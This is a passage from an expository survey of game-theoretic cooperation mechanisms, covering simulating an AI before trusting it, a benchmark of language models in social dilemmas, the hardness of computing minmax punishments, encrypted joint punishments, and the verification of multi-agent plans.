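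Now suppose the saver can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do. It can't be an equilibrium for the AI always to cooperate, because the saver would then skip the simulation and the company would switch to an AI that defects. Instead, both players randomise:

- The AI defects with probability 7%. Simulating then avoids an expected loss of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, exactly what it costs, so the saver is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly.
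- The saver trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates otherwise. A defection then earns the company $150,000/6 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

The company gets the full $25,000 and the saver gets $16,250. The equilibrium is exact, and the saver's outcome gap is $8,750. This gap is 1.25 times the cost of simulating, so it shrinks to zero as that cost does. When the cost falls, the AI defects less often, but the saver still simulates with probability 5/6 because that probability depends only on the company's payoffs.

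Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating the other player lowers the simulating player's payoff only slightly, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players in almost all games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. Simulation can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the simulating player in their model always chooses a best response to what they learn, and the best response is to defect whatever the other player does. Simulation can also help one player and harm the other, and it can harm both if cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

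The result for the saver also requires the simulation to reveal the AI's actual action. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) suppose that it reveals only the probability of each action. In their version of the game, an investor and a robot's owner each gain 20 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, the investor loses 100 and the owner gains 100. Simulating costs the investor 2. An owner whose robot always cooperates can switch to one that cooperates 99% of the time, because an investor who learns this will still invest. The owner can keep lowering the rate to 83.3%, where the investor gains nothing on average from investing. The investor then can't recover the cost of simulating, so in the only equilibrium the investor does not invest.

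Giving the investor a more cautious option can restore cooperation. Suppose this option pays each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and pays the investor −25 and the owner 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, an investor who simulates would switch to the cautious option, which is worse for the owner. The owner therefore doesn't lower the rate below 88%, where a full investment is worth about 5.9 to the investor, more than the simulation cost. In the resulting equilibrium, the owner mostly uses the robot that cooperates 88% of the time and occasionally one that always defects. The investor sometimes simulates and sometimes invests cautiously without simulating. Both players gain if the simulation cost is low enough. For games in general, Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether this kind of simulation adds an equilibrium that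 benefits both players.

### Language models under four mechanisms

*CoopEval* compares several of these constructions with language models as the players. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

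- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects.
- **A public goods game**, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common pool.
- **A trust game**, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- **The traveller's dilemma**, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

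The models played each game unmodified and under four kinds of mechanism. Under repetition, they met the same partner again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Grim trigger sustains cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma if the discount factor is at least 1/2, so 0.8 is well above the threshold. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In one variant, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediators and for contracts with side payments, each model proposed a design, the models voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

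Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, they simulated a population in which the models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
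|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. In theory, repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in these games, so the large differences between their results come from how the models used them. The margins of error are ±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for mediators, so it is uncertain which of those two ranks higher. Selection made defection more common without a mechanism and cooperation more common with one, as theory predicts if the mechanism makes it in a player's own interest to cooperate.

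Reputation did worst. With it, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. More information about the past made the results slightly worse, and so did a higher probability of further rounds, even though that should make cooperation more attractive.

Contracts and mediators depend on good design, but one good proposal was often enough because the models usually recognised it. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80% and 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. Almost all models accepted the winning contracts, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

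## The cost of computing and carrying out a punishment

The constructions so far assume that the players know how to hold a deviator to the minmax value. They can read the punishment off the payoff table in the prisoner's dilemma, but they have to compute it in a larger game. How hard this is depends mainly on how many players are punishing.

### One punisher

With two players, only one punishes. Suppose Player 2 wants to punish Player 1 and plays each action b with probability q(b). Player 2 looks for the probabilities that solve this problem:

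minimise w, subject to Σ q(b) u₁(a, b) ≤ w for every action a of Player 1.

The sum is Player 1's expected payoff from action a, so w is the most that Player 1 can get. The unknowns appear only in sums, never multiplied together, so this is a *linear program*. Computers can solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the game in which two players want to choose different actions, described in the first section, the constraints are 2q ≤ w and 1 − q ≤ w. The solution is q = 1/3 and w = 2/3, which is the minmax value given in that section.

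Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, used the folk theorem to find an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game with average payoffs. The resulting strategies need only a finite number of memory states. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extend the method to games that move between states:

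1. Compute each player's minmax value and the punishment that enforces it.
2. Find the average payoffs that make the smaller of the two players' gains over their minmax values as large as possible.
3. If both players gain, follow a plan with these averages and punish any departure. Otherwise, each player uses the strategy that guarantees their own minmax value.

In the game of choosing different actions, the algorithm makes the players alternate between the two good outcomes. Each player averages a payoff of 1.5, which is 5/6 more than the minmax value.

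In stochastic games, the players have too many strategies to list. The algorithm therefore treats them as a single decision-maker who maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and adjusts the weights until the gains balance. Each adjustment at least halves the remaining search area. If payoffs are at most 100, the error falls below 0.01 after 28 adjustments.

*Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) says that most other algorithms for artificial players in repeated games settle on an equilibrium in which no player responds to earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players always defect.

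### Two punishers with separate lotteries

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and Player 3 loses 1 if all three choices match. Players 1 and 2 want to punish Player 3, and independently choose heads with probabilities p and q. Player 3's expected payoff is −pq from heads and −(1 − p)(1 − q) from tails. The unknowns p and q are now multiplied together, so the problem is no longer a linear program. This game is small enough that the answer is still easy to find. Both punishers toss fair coins, and Player 3's minmax value is −1/4.

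Unless P = NP, no efficient method exists for computing the minmax value in large three-player games. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, prove that even approximating it to within 3/n² is NP-hard when each player has n actions and payoffs are 0 or 1.

The proof turns punishing into colouring a network of m points, where linked points must have different colours. Players 1 and 2 each choose a point and one of three colours for it. Player 3 picks one of these two players and guesses which point that player chose. Player 3 gets 1 for a correct guess, and also gets 1 if players 1 and 2 contradict each other by giving one point two colours or two linked points the same colour.

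If three colours are enough, Players 1 and 2 can agree on a valid colouring and each pick a point at random. They never contradict each other, so Player 3 gets only 1/m on average. Otherwise, Players 1 and 2 must either favour some point, which makes it easier for Player 3 to guess, or risk a contradiction, and Player 3 gets at least 1/m + 1/(3m²). Anyone who could compute the punishment precisely could therefore tell whether three colours are enough, which is an NP-hard problem.

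With 100 points, however, the values in the two cases are close, at 0.01 and about 0.01003. The theorem shows that high precision is hard to achieve in large games, but it doesn't rule out an efficient way to compute a punishment to within a fixed error such as 0.01.

### Why other equilibria are no easier to find

Borgs and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium without computing any minmax value is also hard. Their proof adds a third player, the *kibitzer*, to a two-player game. While the two players choose their actions, the kibitzer names one of them and an alternative action for that player. The named player then pays the kibitzer whatever that player would have gained by switching to the alternative, or receives from the kibitzer whatever the switch would have lost. All other payoffs are 0.

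In the running example, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer can name Player 1 and "defect" to collect 4 − 3 = 1. If both defect, the kibitzer can't collect anything. In general, the kibitzer can profit unless the two players are at a Nash equilibrium of their original game.

Repetition doesn't help the players in the kibitzer's game. The three payoffs always add up to 0, and each player can get at least 0 by responding suitably to the others' strategies, so every equilibrium gives everyone exactly 0. The players therefore have no future reward to withdraw from a deviator, and in every round of an equilibrium the two original players must play a Nash equilibrium of their one-shot game.

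An efficient algorithm for three-player repeated games would thus also find equilibria of two-player one-shot games. Finding those equilibria is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but are believed to have no efficient algorithm in general. So finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is easier when the game is repeated than when it is played once, but adding a third player removes this advantage.

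The hardness result also covers approximate equilibria. For any positive constants c and d, it applies to an allowance of ε = 1/nᶜ and any discount factor up to 1 − 1/nᵈ, even if all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1. An ε/16-equilibrium of the three-player repeated game yields an ε-equilibrium of the two-player one-shot game. Again, the theorem doesn't cover an allowance that stays fixed as the game grows.

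In folk theorems, each player usually gets strictly more than their minmax value, which is impossible in the kibitzer's game. Borgs and colleagues address this by letting the players harm one another slightly, which lowers the minmax values below 0. The problem stays hard if the harm is small compared with ε.

Restricting the type of game only sometimes makes the minmax value easier to compute. It is still NP-hard to compute in symmetric three-player games, and in games where many players choose routes through a congested network. It is easy to approximate when players have a fixed number of actions and their payoffs depend only on how many others take each action, but one-shot equilibria are easy to approximate in those games too. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for most games. In 2013 Andersen and Conitzer described an algorithm that usually finds an equilibrium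 quickly in randomly generated repeated games, including games with more than two players.

### Sharing a secret lottery

The punishers' problem becomes a linear program again if they can use a joint lottery, because the unknowns are then the probabilities of combinations of actions. In the heads-or-tails game, Players 1 and 2 could toss one coin and both choose the side it shows. Player 3 would then match them half the time and get −1/2 on average, instead of −1/4 against separate coins. This works only if Player 3 doesn't learn the result before choosing, since Player 3 could otherwise choose the other side and lose nothing.

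*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that players can arrange such a lottery in front of the deviator using encryption, as in the protocols that replace a trusted adviser. Halpern, Pass and Seeman change the model of Borgs and colleagues in two ways. A deviation counts only if a player could compute it in polynomial time, and players can remember private information, such as a secret key, from one round to the next.

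The algorithm first uses linear programs to find a correlated equilibrium of the base game and a joint punishment against each player. It converts the correlated equilibrium into a fixed sequence in which each combination of actions appears about as often as its probability requires. For three players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, a sequence of at most 1,608 rounds brings every average to within 0.01 of its target or above. The players then follow a strategy with three phases:

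1. **Following the sequence.** The players repeat the sequence for as long as everyone complies. It involves no randomising, so a deviation is visible at once.
2. **Exchanging a secret.** Each punisher creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which is needed to read it. The punishers announce their public keys through their actions in the game, with some actions standing for 0 and the others for 1. One punisher then chooses a random number, called the *seed*, and sends it to each of the others in encrypted form.
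3. **Punishing together.** The punishers put the seed and the number of the round into a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed. The output determines which combination of actions they play. They continue for ever.

The deviator sees every message in the second phase but cannot read the seed. Halpern and colleagues prove that the deviator gains only a negligible amount from the punishers' use of encryption instead of true randomness. A program that could predict the punishers' actions well enough to gain more could also be used to distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one or to break the encryption.

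### How large the incentive gap is

Measure payoffs so that the minmax value against a joint punishment is 0, and let a be the highest payoff in the game. Suppose the players want an incentive gap of at most 1/q. The proof allows a third of this for each of three errors:

- The sequence only approximates the frequencies of the correlated equilibrium.
- With discounting, rounds early in the sequence count for more than later ones.
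- A deviator may get up to a in every round of the second phase, before the joint punishment starts.

If the second phase lasts m rounds, the third error is at most (1 − β)ma, apart from the negligible gain during the punishment. The second and third errors become as small as desired if the players are patient enough, and a longer sequence reduces the first. Halpern and colleagues therefore obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of players and every allowance 1/q(n), where q is a polynomial. The required discount factor is 1 minus the reciprocal of another polynomial.

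The waiting time can still be long. Suppose the second phase takes 4,000 rounds, a = 1 and the target gap is 0.01. To keep the third error below a third of that gap, players must expect to meet about 1.2 million times. This number is so large mainly because they can communicate only through their actions, at one bit per round. A private channel outside the game would let them exchange the seed much faster.

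This result is consistent with the one by Borgs and colleagues, who allow deviators unlimited computing power, with which they could decrypt the seed. In the kibitzer's game, the two original players can punish the kibitzer with a secret lottery over a correlated equilibrium of their own game. The players can find this lottery with a linear program, and it leaves the kibitzer with no profit on average, so they don't need to find a Nash equilibrium, which is a hard problem.

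The guarantee depends on secure public-key encryption existing, and it applies only to sufficiently large games because the keys get longer as the game grows. Gossner used a similar strategy in 2000 for three players who don't discount future payoffs, but did not address how to compute it.

### Making the encrypted punishment credible

Permanent punishment may hurt the punishers, so this strategy isn't subgame perfect. Halpern and colleagues limit the third phase, punishment, to a fixed number of rounds, after which everyone returns to the sequence. In Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy, players also punish anyone who fails to punish. Halpern and colleagues leave this out because limited punishment is already approximately subgame perfect for patient players.

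Encryption adds a difficulty because the strategy must also be an approximate equilibrium after histories in which the public keys have already appeared. For any public key, some short program contains the matching private key, even if nobody could find that program in a reasonable time. A deviator using that program could predict the whole punishment. The players therefore create new keys and a new seed after each deviation from the sequence, so that a lucky guess helps in only one punishment.

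A player might also reach the third phase without the seed, for example because a deviation has changed the player's memory. In that case, the player takes a fixed action until the phase ends. With these additions, no player can gain more than 1/q after any history, whatever the players have stored in memory.

The punishment must last much longer than the exchange of keys, because a player could deviate again each time the sequence resumed. With a 4,000-round exchange and a = 1, that player would collect up to 4,000 in every cycle. To keep the average below 0.005 per round, the punishment must last about 800,000 rounds. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, a punisher might gain 2 per round by refusing to punish. Keeping that gain below 0.01 when averaged over all meetings requires the players to expect about 160 million meetings.

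### Checking a suggested plan

Players may also have to learn how the game works before they can punish anyone. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, require that the players' learning algorithms themselves form an equilibrium and that, after polynomial time, a deviation no longer benefits the player who makes it. They prove that such algorithms exist for repeated games with perfect monitoring, but not always when monitoring is imperfect.

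*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) starts from a suggested plan and tests whether punishments can support it. The agents move through a game with a known number of steps but unknown transition probabilities. Each agent's score is the probability that it achieves its goal. The algorithm trains the agents to cooperate on various combinations of goals, ranks the resulting plans by average score and checks them in that order.

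In one example, three cars approach a crossing from the east and a black car approaches from the north. The best plan lets the three cars achieve their goals while the black car waits. But the blue car, which leads the three, must stay a car's length ahead of the other two, and the black car can enter this gap. The others can't prevent this, so the algorithm rejects the plan. It eventually accepts one in which the black and blue cars achieve their goals.

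To check a plan π, the algorithm considers each agent j in turn. Let Jⱼ(π) be the agent's score under the plan, and let devⱼ be the highest score it can get by leaving at the best moment, if the others then respond with the best possible punishment. The verification theorem states that some set of punishments turns π into an ε-equilibrium if and only if

devⱼ ≤ Jⱼ(π) + ε for every agent j.

The algorithm can consider the agents separately because only one deviates at a time, so punishments meant for the others never affect the deviating agent's score. The plan must be deterministic, which makes the first departure visible.

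To find devⱼ, the algorithm constructs a game between agent j and a single opponent who controls all the other agents. The game tracks the state, the point reached in the plan, agent j's progress towards its goal, and whether agent j has deviated. Until agent j deviates, the other agents follow the plan whatever the opponent chooses. The algorithm then solves the game by working backwards from the last step.

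Treating the punishers as one opponent avoids the hardness result of Borgs and colleagues, but it assumes that the punishers can randomise jointly. Suppose a plan for the heads-or-tails game gives Player 3 a long-run average of −0.45. If the punishers shared a secret coin, Player 3 would get −0.5 after leaving the plan, so the plan would pass the test. If they could only toss separate coins, Player 3 would get −0.25 and gain 0.2 by leaving. The test also allows punishments that hurt the punishers, because it checks for a Nash equilibrium rather than a subgame-perfect one.

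### What the check costs

The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by trying every joint action repeatedly in every state it discovers. Let S be the number of states, A the number of joint actions and H the number of steps. Let N be S multiplied by the number of memory states in the plan and the number of stages in an agent's progress. To estimate every devⱼ to within δ with probability at least 1 − p, the algorithm tries each joint action in each state

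2(NH²/δ)² log(2S²A/p)

times. It accepts a plan only if the estimated devⱼ is at most Jⱼ(π) + ε − δ for every agent. With probability at least 1 − p, any plan it returns is therefore an ε-equilibrium. The same samples serve for all the plans it checks.

The formula requires far more samples than anyone could collect. With 100 states, five memory states, five stages of progress, ten steps, 16 joint actions, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, it gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ trials of each action in each state. Jothimurugan and colleagues used 1,000 in their experiments, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover their results.

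The experiments set ε to 0.06 and compared the algorithm with two others. One, stage-by-stage planning, works backwards and picks the best one-shot equilibrium at each step, without punishing past deviations. In the other, every agent learns separately. The experiments measured the incentive gap by training each agent to exploit the finished plan, so an imperfectly trained agent would make the gap look too small. Each cell of the table gives the average score, then the measured gap, for five tasks at the crossing.

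| Task | Plan with punishments | Stage-by-stage planning | Separate learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars, first task | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.51 |
| Three cars, second task | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.00 | 0.23, 0.39 |
| Four cars, as in the example | 0.49, 0.00 | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| Four cars, blue car need not keep its distance | 0.55, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.20 |
| Five cars | 0.58, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01 | No result in 24 hours |

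Jothimurugan and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times per task. Their algorithm always finished within 24 hours, while stage-by-stage planning finished only four of ten runs on the second three-car task and seven of ten on the five-car task. They also tested six tasks on a single-lane track and five on a small grid. In each of the 16 tasks, the average measured gap of their algorithm was at most 0.01. Its average score was higher than that of stage-by-stage planning in eight tasks, equal in four and lower in four. In six of the eight tasks where it scored higher, the difference was more than 0.3, and in three of those six all the agents could succeed.

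The number of plans to check can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and the algorithm may still miss the best one. In the four-car task where the blue car need not keep its distance, three cars could succeed in equilibrium if the blue car waited in the middle of the crossing for the two behind it. The algorithm did not consider this plan and returned one in which two cars succeed. However, the verification step works for any deterministic plan with finite memory, so an adviser who thought of the better plan could use that step to check it.
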